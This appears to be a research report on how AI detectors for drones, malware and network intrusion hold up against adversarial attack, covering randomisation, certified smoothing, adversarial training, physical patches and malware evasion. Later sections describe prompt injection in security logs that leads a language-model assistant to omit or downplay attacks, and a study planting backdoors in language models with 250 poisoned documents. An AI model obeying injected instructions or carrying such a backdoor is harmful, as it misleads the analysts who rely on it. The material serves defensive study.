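A detector can also store several models and pick one at random for each input, which is a mixed strategy like the patrol's. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) shows that if a defender retrains a fixed classifier against the best attack on it, a different attack becomes the best one, so the two sides never settle. It also proves that for any fixed classifier, some mixture of two classifiers does better in the worst case.

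In the paper's toy example, eight attacks succeed against a fixed classifier. Adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to fool the classifier, reduces this to seven. Choosing between two classifiers at random, with equal probability, reduces the average to 6.5. This makes some new attacks possible, but most attacks now work only half the time. The proof assumes that the attacker does not randomise and incurs a small penalty for altering inputs, such as a greater risk of being noticed.

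Pinot and colleagues also built such a mixture, using an adversarially trained model 80 percent of the time and a second model, trained on attacks against the first, 20 percent of the time. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the mixture was 55 percent accurate under attack, compared with 42 percent for a single adversarially trained model.

Two years later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that this advantage had depended on a weak attack. The original attack followed the average of the two models' error scores, which can lead to a compromise image that fools neither model. Their attack dealt with the models one at a time. In their reproduction, the mixture's accuracy fell from 61.1 percent under the old attack to 40.7 percent under the new one. The first model alone, which was adversarially trained, had 45.7 percent, so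 the defender would have done better to use it all the time.

They also attacked a mixture of three models that looked ideal because each correctly classified about 87 percent of the adversarial examples made for the others. The mixture's accuracy was 43.4 percent under the old attack and 14.9 percent under the new one. Models can resist examples made for one another and still be vulnerable to an image designed to fool several at once.

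Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when mixing two models helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the models' error rates under attack. Let P be the share of inputs where the attacker can fool either model but can't fool both with the same altered input. Mixing helps only if

P > |η₁ − η₂|.

The best mixture is then always a coin toss, with an error rate of (η₁ + η₂ − P)/2. For example, if the models' error rates are 50 and 54 percent and P is 10 percent, mixing reduces the error rate to 47 percent. If the second model's error rate is 70 percent, the 20-point difference between the models exceeds P, and the defender should use only the first model. This explains why the earlier mixture failed, as its second model was wrong on practically every input when attacked directly.

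*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proved that the error rate under attack of a mixture of any number of models is the average of the models' own error rates minus a term called the matching penny gap. At each input, this gap is the share of models that the attacker can fool separately minus the largest share that one altered input can fool at once, with each model weighted by how often the detector uses it. If one altered input can fool most of the models, the gap is small and mixing achieves little.

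Adversarial examples made for one model often fool others, which limits the gain from picking a model at random for each input. If no adversarial example ever fooled two models, four models that each fail on 51 percent of attacked inputs could have a combined error rate as low as 13 percent. With a training method designed for such mixtures, Dbouk and Shanbhag raised accuracy under attack from 48.7 percent with one model to 52.1 percent with four. Running all four models on every input and averaging their outputs gave almost the same accuracy but took four times as much computation. Random choice may therefore be more useful for saving computing power on a small device than for surprising an attacker.

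Many detectors only have to decide between "threat" and "no threat". For two classes, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that a suitable weighted vote among the same models does at least as well as choosing one at random. This is compatible with the 2020 proof, which assumed that attackers incur a penalty for altering inputs. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) mathematically constructed cases with more than two classes where randomness significantly reduces the lowest achievable error rate. They also identified three conditions that the data must meet for this to happen.

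### Randomised smoothing

In randomised smoothing, the detector makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. With enough copies, repeated runs on the same image almost always give the same answer, so the method does not depend on surprising the attacker.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer stays the same for any alteration smaller than the certified radius

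R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the strength of the noise and p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

In the proof, an attacker alters the image by a distance d, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. In the worst case, the boundary between the two answers is flat and perpendicular to the cloud's movement, and the winning answer's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, the probability falls from 99 to 91 percent at a distance of 0.5, and to 50 percent, where the vote could change, at 1.16.

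The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, on a scale where 1 is the full range of brightness. A distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel completely, or 100 pixels by a tenth of the range. Even a distance of 1.16, spread evenly over a typical image of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each colour value by less than one of the 255 steps of brightness.

Noise also makes ordinary images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues report these results for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with the best noise level for each radius:

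| Radius | Correct and certified at this radius | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

For comparison, the undefended ImageNet classifier that Athalye and colleagues used was right 78 percent of the time.

The other drawback is computation. The detector can't calculate p exactly, so it estimates p from the noisy copies and allows for sampling error. Suppose every copy gets the same answer and the defender wants 99.9 percent confidence. With σ at 0.5, 100 copies certify a radius of about 0.75, and it takes 100,000 copies to reach 1.9. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor to certify 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 copies each, or nearly two minutes per image. A defence against drones could not wait that long, although it could take a vote over far fewer copies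 and accept a smaller certified radius or none. *LipNeXt* (2026) notes that the certificates are probabilistic, so a few may be wrong, and that reducing this risk takes more copies.

Researchers are trying to reduce the computation that smoothing requires. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result of the vote, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) avoids most of the noisy runs and includes tests on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Smoothing still seems to scale better to large models and datasets than other certification methods, according to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026).

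The radius covers only small changes to the numbers that enter the classifier. A sticker that changes 1,000 pixels by 100 brightness steps each has a distance of about 12, more than ten times the radius in the example. The guarantee also does not apply if the attacker has poisoned the training data or jammed the sensor. It ensures only that the answer will not change, so it may cover a wrong answer, such as mistaking a drone for a bird. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) observes that certified radii are typically smaller than changes that people can't see, and concludes that no current defence combines provable guarantees, practical robustness and the ability to scale.

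### Moving target defence

Moving target defence keeps changing a network's addresses, or the software on its machines, so that whatever an attacker learns goes out of date. Radios that hop between frequencies use the same principle. A message sent to one address reaches only the machine that is there at that moment, so the attacker has to search for the target. By contrast, a single altered image can fool a detector under many of its random settings.

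Suppose a machine is at one of N addresses, all equally likely, and an attacker tries them in random order without repeats. If the machine stays put, it is equally likely to turn up on any probe from the first to the Nth, so the average search takes

(1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2 probes.

If the defender moves the machine to a new random address after every probe, the attacker learns nothing from past failures, and each probe has a 1/N chance of success. The attacker always makes one probe and starts again if it misses, so the average number of probes E satisfies E = 1 + (1 − 1/N)E, which gives E = N.

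With 256 addresses, even constant reshuffling raises the average search only from 128.5 probes to 256, which is not quite double. A defender could get the same benefit by using twice as many addresses and never moving. The gain is smaller still if the attacker only needs to find one of several machines. With eight machines on 256 addresses, the first hit takes an average of 28.6 probes on a fixed network and 32 on a constantly reshuffled one.

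Reshuffling helps more against an attacker who scans first and comes back later, because an old list of addresses is then no better than guessing. It can also help more if the scanner follows a pattern. *LLM* (2026) describes a method that uses a neural network to predict which addresses a scanner will try next and moves machines off them. (The name stands for "LSTM Look-Ahead Moving Target Defense", and the method does not use a language model.) In simulations with eight machines and 256 addresses, automated scanners that mixed several search strategies found fewer targets against this method than against a fixed network or random address changes. Against purely random scanning, the method did about as well as an existing random one, as expected when there is no pattern to predict.

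The defender also has to change the network faster than the attacker can break into it. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers had an hour to break into undefended test networks and collect "flags", which are markers that prove a break-in. They took all 6 flags on a network of six machines and 20 of the 30 on a network of thirty. A defence that changed the machines' addresses once a day would probably not have interrupted them.

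Defenders can also feed attackers false information. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) tested a system that plants decoys in a web application and reroutes confirmed attackers to an isolated copy. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model broke into the real application in 26 of 40 tasks without the defence and in 5 with it. An automated attacker called ARTEX went from 20 break-ins to none, although only 31 of its 40 runs against the defence were valid. ARTEX's attacks still worked on the copy, so the system diverted them without fixing the application's weaknesses. An attack can also reach the real application before the system confirms that it is hostile. These results are much stronger evidence than the scanning simulations, but they support deception and rerouting, not address changes.

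All this movement causes problems for legitimate users. If addresses change every ten minutes and the network does not preserve open connections, a two-hour file transfer will break about a dozen times. Networks can avoid this by giving each machine a fixed real address and a changing virtual one, and translating between them, but the translation equipment then has to work without interruption. Firewall rules and logs that refer to addresses become harder to use, and staff may struggle to tell a fault from a planned change. The main risk with decoys is that a false alarm sends a customer to the isolated copy, where their work never reaches the real system.

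Legitimate users also need a way to look up the current address, and an attacker who has taken over one of their computers can look it up too. Changing the software has a similar limit to mixing models. If most versions share the same flaw, one attack will work on most of them. The defender also has to test and update every version.

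## Can a detector be trained to resist inputs made to fool it?

Choosing among models at random helps little when one altered image can fool them all, so many researchers have tried to make each model harder to fool. The most widely studied method is adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs altered to fool it. In principle it works with any sensor that produces numerical data, including infrared cameras and radars, but its effects have been measured best on ordinary photographs.

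### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed adversarial training as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximise over δ in S: L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and θ stands for the model's adjustable weights. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and δ is one of them. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises a given model's loss the most. In the outer part, the defender looks for weights that keep the loss low even after that change.

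For CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, S usually lets every colour value move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Training then goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a small random change to each.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, and move every colour value slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Pull back any value that has moved more than 8 steps from the original.
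3. Repeat step 2 several times (Mądry and colleagues did it seven times).
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, and go on to the next batch.

The search in steps 2 and 3 may not find the worst change, so the method, unlike randomised smoothing, gives no proof of safety. But when the researchers started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, it consistently ended at similar losses. This suggests that much worse changes are rare or hard to find in this way. A weak search is not enough, because networks trained on changes made in a single large step learned to resist those changes but had no protection against changes made in repeated steps.

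### Robust accuracy since 2018

A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures this with a standard set of four attacks and lowers a model's score if someone finds a stronger attack. The leading CIFAR-10 model in April 2026 came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

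| CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy without an attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, presented in 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Adversarial training works against this kind of attack, but the attacks still fool the best model on about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right. That model had held first place for about two years. On a harder version with 100 classes, the leading model on RobustBench gets 75.2 percent of images right without an attack and 42.7 percent under attack.

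Claims to have beaten the leading model should be treated with caution. MeanSparse, a modified version of that model, scored 75.3 percent in the standard test but 73.1 percent under a stronger attack. Another defence fell from 71.3 to 64.2 percent. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that a new final layer raises the leading model's robust accuracy from 74.1 to 76.4 percent and lowers its ordinary accuracy from 93.7 to 91.9 percent. The design makes gradients unreliable, so the researchers built attacks to get around this, but outside researchers may still find better ones.

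More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. With a ten-step search, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Bartoldson and colleagues also used 300 million synthetic images. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90 percent. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end graphics processors.

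They also showed some of the attacked images to people, who labelled about 90 percent correctly. In the remaining cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. A perfect score on this benchmark would therefore require matching some labels that people would reject.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report accuracy with and without an attack, but rarely report how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for nearly all of 186 robust models, though about half of the comparisons use a closely related network because no figure existed for the exact one. Under the usual limits on how much an attack can change each colour value, the robust models were on average less accurate by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on the larger ImageNet collection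 and 17.5 on the 100-class set. Only two robust models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point.

The extra false alarms occur every day, whether or not anyone attacks, so a base that rarely faces altered images might lose more from them than it gains in protection.

### Why protection may not carry over

Adversarial training covers only the changes in S. It can make a model more vulnerable to other changes, as a simple example shows. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose two detectors each multiply these values by weights and add up the results. Detector A gives every value a weight of 0.01, while detector B gives one value a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0.

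| Attacker's change | Largest effect on A's score | Largest effect on B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| One value by the full range | 0.01 | 1 |

Training against tiny changes across the whole input favours a detector like B, which a single bright spot can fool. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that for a simple statistical task of this kind, no classifier can do better than guessing when its accuracy is averaged over both attacks.

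Real networks also showed a trade-off, though a milder one. A CIFAR-10 network trained against small changes to all of an image's values had 71.0 percent accuracy against such changes, which were half the size that RobustBench allows. When the attacker could also choose larger changes to fewer values, accuracy fell to 16.4 percent. When the other option was to rotate and shift the image slightly, it fell to 8.7 percent.

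Training on both kinds of change raised these figures to 61.1 and 65.7 percent. But an attacker who combined a partial rotation with partial pixel changes reduced the second figure to 56.0 percent. The computation needed for training also rises in proportion to the number of kinds of change. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) found that training against elastic distortions, which stretch an image like rubber, sometimes made models less resistant to other changes.

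The designer therefore has to choose S to match what an enemy can do to that sensor. An enemy has to change how warm an object looks to fool an infrared camera, which a printed colour pattern may not do, and has to change what the object reflects to fool a radar. Training a network against small changes in brightness doesn't guarantee protection against either kind of change.

### Patches and camouflage

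Most of these figures are for classifiers, which give a whole image one label. An object detector also has to find each object and draw a box around it. Its usual score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. Undefended detectors are as fragile as undefended classifiers. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) reports that pixel changes about as small as those in RobustBench cut a modern detector's score from 42.1 to 0.97.

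A drone's owner usually can't edit the pixels in a base's camera, so it is easier to paint the drone or stick a printed patch on it. The patch can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, but it has to work from many positions, and the attacker can't adjust it in flight.

Researchers often test patches digitally, by pasting them into photographs and adjusting their shape for the viewing angle. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, checked how well this predicts the effect of real patches. They designed patches for seven objects, including road signs and a laptop, to make a classifier give a particular wrong label. They then printed the patches, attached them to the objects and took about 300 photographs of each object from different positions.

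| Distance | Viewing angle | Success of the printed patch | Digital prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 63% | 50% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30% | 58% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 60% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 61% | 44% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49% | 47% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 67% | 56% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 25% | 14% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20% | 8% |
| All photographs | | 45% | 52% |

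The overall averages are close only because large errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The digital test greatly overstated the danger at close range and steep angles, where the pasted pattern stayed more legible than a real one would. It understated the danger from almost every other position, so a defender who relied on the test would worry about the wrong places.

Yuan and Zhang instead rebuilt each scene as a 3D model and placed the patch in it. This method predicted 46 percent overall and was much more accurate up close. Beyond 3 metres and nearly head-on, however, it predicted 42 percent when the true figure was 25. An air-base camera has to work at far longer distances than any in this trial.

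Trials with object detectors also show that at least some patches become less effective with distance. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), Zheng, Sun and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, from angles up to 90 degrees to either side and at five light levels. The detector's average precision on people rose from about 60 to 85 as distance increased. Brighter light also weakened the patches.

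By contrast, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes patches that stayed fairly effective across distances and angles, with only 20 trials for each combination. A patch that works 80 percent of the time will usually succeed in 13 to 19 of 20 trials, so moderate differences between positions could easily go unnoticed.

Differences between trials may also come from the people wearing the patches, because pose, clothing and background all affect the result. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises many researchers for showing isolated successes without controlling for these factors. Its own tests used life-size cardboard figures, controlled laboratory lighting and patches shown on a digital screen. This makes it easier to compare patches fairly, but a screen doesn't fade, crease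 or reflect light as printed cloth does.

Ground-level photographs of people are a poor substitute for the images that armed forces use. From above, a camera may see only a vehicle's roof, and a patch on it may cover only a few pixels. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists work closer to military conditions, including attacks on tracking software tested with drone video, vehicle camouflage tested in a game engine, and a 2026 attack on detectors tested with infrared image collections. The drone-video attacks were digital and the camouflage test was simulated, so neither shows how well paint on a real vehicle would work. Yuan and Zhang's results suggest that such tests could either overstate or understate the real effect.

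### Finding and removing patches

Adversarial training on small changes is poorly suited to patches, which change a few pixels a lot. Most patch defences are instead designed to find the patch and blank it out before the image reaches the detector. Zheng and colleagues compared nine such defences on 11 detectors, using 94 patches designed to hide people. The table shows average precision on people for five of the defences.

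| Defence | How it finds a patch | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7 | |
| NutNet | A generative model picks out areas unlike ordinary images | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | A large segmentation model divides up the image, and the defence removes areas that don't belong | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | A second detector looks for patches | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| SAC | A smaller segmentation model outlines patches | 60.9 | 20.6 |
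| Zmask | The defence looks for unusually strong activity inside the network | 56.7 | 6.4 |

These are large improvements. NutNet takes about 71 milliseconds per image, while PAD takes about 30 seconds, which is far too slow for tracking a drone. With printed patches, PAD also tended to mistake people for patches and remove them, which is what the attacker wanted.

Natural-looking patches, such as a picture of a dog, were harder to remove. Six defences changed the score by between −6 and +13 points against two types of these patches. But these patches were also weaker, so an attacker may have to choose between a strong patch and an inconspicuous one. The undefended detectors scored above 70 against them, compared with 34 to 44 against three more artificial-looking types.

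Training on a wider variety of patches can help, even against types left out of training. Retraining raised SAC's score against one such type from 4 to 71. Another defence improved only from 18 to 22 on the same patches, so the benefit is hard to predict.

All of these scores are for patches designed without the defence in mind. When Zheng and colleagues designed new patches with full knowledge of each defence, they could substantially bypass several defences. PAD held up well, but SAC was easy to beat. NutNet, the best performer in the ordinary test, was more vulnerable than a slower defence that uses a diffusion model.

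Some explanations for why these defences survived are more reassuring than others. PAD's large model makes it hard to calculate useful gradients, and the diffusion model's randomness has a similar effect. Athalye and colleagues broke several defences that had looked strong for the same reasons, so a better attack might break these two defences as well. Zmask and Jedi look for features that a patch seems to need in order to work. Attackers can suppress those features, but doing so makes the patch less effective. That is a better reason to expect lasting protection, although both defences had low average scores in the ordinary test.

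### Certified defences and warning flags

A certified patch defence comes with a proof that holds for any pattern on the patch, provided the patch stays within stated limits. ObjectSeeker, for example, draws a line across the image, hides everything on one side and runs the detector on the rest. It repeats this with many horizontal and vertical lines. If one version hides the whole patch but leaves enough of the object visible, the detector can still find the object, whatever is printed on the patch.

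An adaptive attacker can get around this proof only by breaking its assumptions, for instance by using more patches than it allows. Zheng and colleagues note that the computation ObjectSeeker needs grows exponentially with the number of patches. In their test with one patch and one common detector, average precision was 32.2 without a defence, 69.2 with ObjectSeeker and 87.4 with NutNet. NutNet did better against this attack but, being uncertified, has no guarantee against others. ObjectSeeker's 69.2 is its score against this one attack, not the share of objects that the proof covers.

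A detector can also raise an alert when something looks wrong and leave the decision to someone else. DetectorGuard, the other certified defence in the comparison, runs a second model that checks for signs of any object, and raises an alert if that model finds something where the main detector reports nothing. DetectorGuard's average precision in the same test was 68.5.

Detectors that only look for unusual inputs have a poor record against adaptive attacks. Mądry and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for an input that fools the main model and also looks normal to the detector.

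Like false alarms, needless flags add to the crew's work. The crew needs another way to check each flagged object, or the flags will only delay them. An enemy could also put patches on cheap decoys to set off alerts.

### DARPA's GARD programme

DARPA (2019), the US military's research agency, announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) to develop broader defences, because it said existing ones protected only against specific attacks chosen in advance. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, writes in *GARD* (2022) that the programme also sought a theory of what makes machine-learning systems vulnerable and which properties make them more robust.

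GARD's best-documented products are tools for testing. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a testbed that runs defences against known attacks in repeatable scenarios. It also describes work to improve the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an existing library of attacks and defences. The programme also used APRICOT (ExecutiveGov, 2021), a public collection of 1,011 photographs of 60 physical patches. Yuan and Zhang point out that each photograph in such a collection records only one distance, angle and lighting condition, so it can't show where a patch stops working.

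In March 2024, DARPA handed GARD's results to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The tools make it easier to expose a weak defence, but RobustBench's figures suggest that the general protection GARD was meant to find is still missing. A year later, DARPA acknowledged in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that most demonstrations of attacks still came from laboratories, and that there was no well-developed way to check AI systems already in military use for weaknesses to such attacks.

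## How do AI cyber defences hold up when the attacker targets the AI?

Attackers have less freedom to alter a malicious program than a photograph, because changing any pixel still leaves a valid image, but a careless change to a program can stop it from running. This helps the AI detectors that guard computers against malware and intruders. Other defensive AI systems depend on that protection, since even a drone detector runs on ordinary software and receives its data over a network.

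### Evasive programs still have to run

A malware detector usually converts each program into a list of features, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. An attacker can work out which features to change, but then needs a working program that has the new features. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four conditions for a realistic attack:

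- The attacker has a practical way to make the changes.
- The altered program still does its malicious work.
- It looks plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The changes survive routine processing, such as the removal of unused code.

Together these conditions form the problem-space constraint. In practice, an attacker can easily add features but often can't remove them. An app that steals text messages needs permission to read them, however much harmless code the attacker adds.

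The constraint gave little protection. Pierazzi and colleagues built a tool that adds code from harmless Android apps to malicious ones, and gave it full details of two detectors, a standard one and a version hardened against evasion. The tool crashed on some apps, but every altered app it completed got past both detectors. Altering an app took less than two minutes on average. The hardened detector forced the tool to change more features, but this made the attack only slightly harder. The hardened detector also caught only 4,108 of 5,952 unaltered malicious apps, while the standard one caught 5,330.

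In a monotonic classifier, extra features can only raise a program's suspicion score, so adding harmless code doesn't help the attacker. But Pierazzi and colleagues note that with Windows malware, this design produced many false alarms and reduced the detection rate by an average of 13 percent.

Attackers can succeed with much less knowledge. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking program against substitute detectors. The program then submitted up to 20 versions of each malicious app to the real detector and learned only whether each was labelled "malicious" or "harmless". Across seven types of Android detector, 78.8 percent of the apps got through, after an average of 7.4 submissions per app. When the harmless code added to the apps was chosen at random, 59.4 percent still got through, which means much of the success required no skill. A defender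 could refuse repeated submissions, but 43.3 percent of apps prepared against a substitute got past the real detector without any feedback from it.

Adversarial training helped as long as the defender had anticipated the attacker's options. For attackers with full access, it cut the success rate to 9.9 percent with the attack used in training and 16.3 percent with a different one. McFadden and colleagues then trained detectors on only half of the available code changes. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7 percent of the time, while one with the full set succeeded 91.3 percent. Image classifiers are also vulnerable to kinds of changes that their training left out.

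Network attacks face a similar constraint, because the altered traffic must consist of valid packets and still carry out the attack. Many studies directly change the feature values given to the detector, which can describe traffic that nobody could send, such as a connection with a negative number of bytes. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) rules out the obvious cases but acknowledges that a real attacker might be unable to send the remaining traffic. Such tests can therefore overstate the danger. Even so, *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) concludes from earlier research that practical evasion is possible.

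### Real evasive malware and ageing detectors

Laboratory attacks may differ from what criminals do, so it helps to test detectors on malware that has already evaded detection. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected data on 3.2 million files, including 6,315 malicious ones that about 70 antivirus products all missed at first. They trained a simple detector on 52 weeks of files, then tested it on files from the next 12 weeks and on the 6,315 evasive ones, using the same 303,000 harmless files in each test.

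| Malicious files in the test | Number | Score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary malware | 303,000 | 0.997 |
| Malware families absent from the training data | 2,709 | 0.899 |
| Files that all antivirus products missed at first | 6,315 | 0.572 |

The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which falls when a detector misses malware or flags harmless files. It also tends to fall when malware is rarer, so part of the drop from the first row comes from the smaller number of malicious files. But the new families were even rarer than the evasive files and still scored much higher, so the evasive files were also harder to detect. A measure that doesn't depend on the proportion of malware shows the same thing. The detector rates a random harmless file as more suspicious than a random malicious one 0.3 percent of the time for ordinary malware and 4.6 percent for the evasive files.

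The detector still worked well on ordinary malware up to 12 weeks after its training data ended. Over several years, though, both harmless and malicious software change, and a detector that nobody updates gets worse even if nobody attacks it. *Moirae* (2026) tested detectors trained on Android apps from 2011 to 2016. One detector's accuracy fell from 92.5 percent on apps from 2017 to 61.5 percent on apps from 2021. Moirae's own system uses AI agents to run each app and observe what it does, without training on the older apps, and its accuracy stayed between about 87 and 92 percent. However, it caught only about 77 percent of the malicious apps from 2021, partly because some malware doesn't misbehave while under observation.

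McFadden and colleagues measured how their Android malware detectors aged using the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The detectors averaged 80.4 out of 100 in the first month, but 26.7 over three years. Retraining each month on 400 newly labelled apps raised the three-year average to 49.8.

Retraining can also undo a detector's resistance to evasion. Attackers succeeded 0.1 percent of the time against detectors with adversarial training, but 19.4 percent of the time after those detectors were retrained each month on ordinary new apps. Adding altered malware to the monthly data kept the attackers' success rate at 0.6 percent with almost no loss of accuracy. The attackers in this test never changed their methods, so an adaptive attack might do considerably better.

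### Instructions hidden in the evidence

Security teams also use language models to sort alerts, summarise incidents and recommend responses. These assistants read logs, and attackers write some of the text in those logs. For example, a failed login records whatever the attacker typed as a username. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in such data, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator.

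*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested four kinds of injection on an assistant built on GPT-4o mini, a small, old OpenAI model. An injection succeeded if it made the assistant call an attack harmless, leave it out, play it down or recommend doing nothing.

| Defence | Average success, all tasks | Success of the best attack on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 96% |
| Mark log fields as untrusted data | 17.3% | 75% |
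| Mark fields and filter out suspicious phrases | 13.2% | 35% |
| Mark fields and allow only fixed answers | 11.8% | 38% |

The averages make the assistant look safer than it was, because they include two kinds of injection that rarely or never worked, and a real attacker would use the kinds that did. Restricting the assistant to a fixed set of answers did not stop it from choosing the wrong one. When the injected text claimed to come from a security manager, the undefended assistant labelled 68 percent of malicious entries harmless. Marking the fields reduced this to 15 percent, but only to 33 percent when the assistant also had to choose from a fixed set of answers.

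Successful injections can be hard to notice. In the 96 percent case, the summaries omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. None explicitly called it harmless, so a monitor that looked only for false "harmless" labels would have missed nearly all of the successful injections.

The logs were artificial and the attackers could not adjust their wording after seeing the results, so these figures may not match those for a real security team. They may also become outdated quickly. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated assistant based on earlier research. In the simulation, blunt orders to ignore previous instructions worked 92 percent of the time when the assistant sorted alerts without a defence, but they never worked on that task against the real model. Filters are particularly weak against adaptive attacks, because an attacker who can probe a filter can usually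 find wording that gets past it.

A stronger approach limits what the assistant can do after it has read untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes preventing that text from triggering any action with harmful side effects. For example, an assistant that has read a suspicious log could write a report but not delete files or change a firewall. This protection doesn't depend on the model recognising the injection, but it makes the assistant less useful because a person or another program has to carry out the response.

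Designers can also separate data from commands. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a system that controls how untrusted data can affect an agent's actions. In its simplest mode, the agent can pass data from one tool to another but can't read it. A security assistant limited in this way could forward a log to an analyst but couldn't do its main job, which is to judge whether the log shows an attack. The paper measures how useful the agent remains by the share of ordinary tasks it still completes.

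Neither approach protects the assistant's judgment. The assistant in Pandey and Bhujang's tests had no power to act, but a false "harmless" label could still have led an analyst to ignore a break-in. They recommend that the assistant cite the log fields behind any reassuring verdict, and that a person review serious cases before anyone closes them. A stricter rule would let the assistant raise an alert's priority but never lower it. An injection could no longer hide an attack that another detector had flagged. However, analysts would have just as many alerts to read, and an attacker could distract them by making the assistant raise the priority of trivial ones.

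### How much tampered data does it take?

Monthly retraining keeps a detector current, but also gives attackers regular chances to poison the training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of that data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each with a backdoor that made it write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

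A backdoor planted with 100 poisoned documents failed, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

Spot checks are unlikely to find so few poisoned documents. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 260 million documents if each averaged 1,000 tokens. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have only about a 1 percent chance of seeing a poisoned one.

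An attacker may need more documents to teach a model something subtler than writing gibberish. But when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The figure of 250 may not apply to a drone detector trained on a few thousand recordings, which is a very different kind of model. In a separate test, further training on clean data weakened a backdoor only slowly, so an owner can't assume that the next routine update will remove one.

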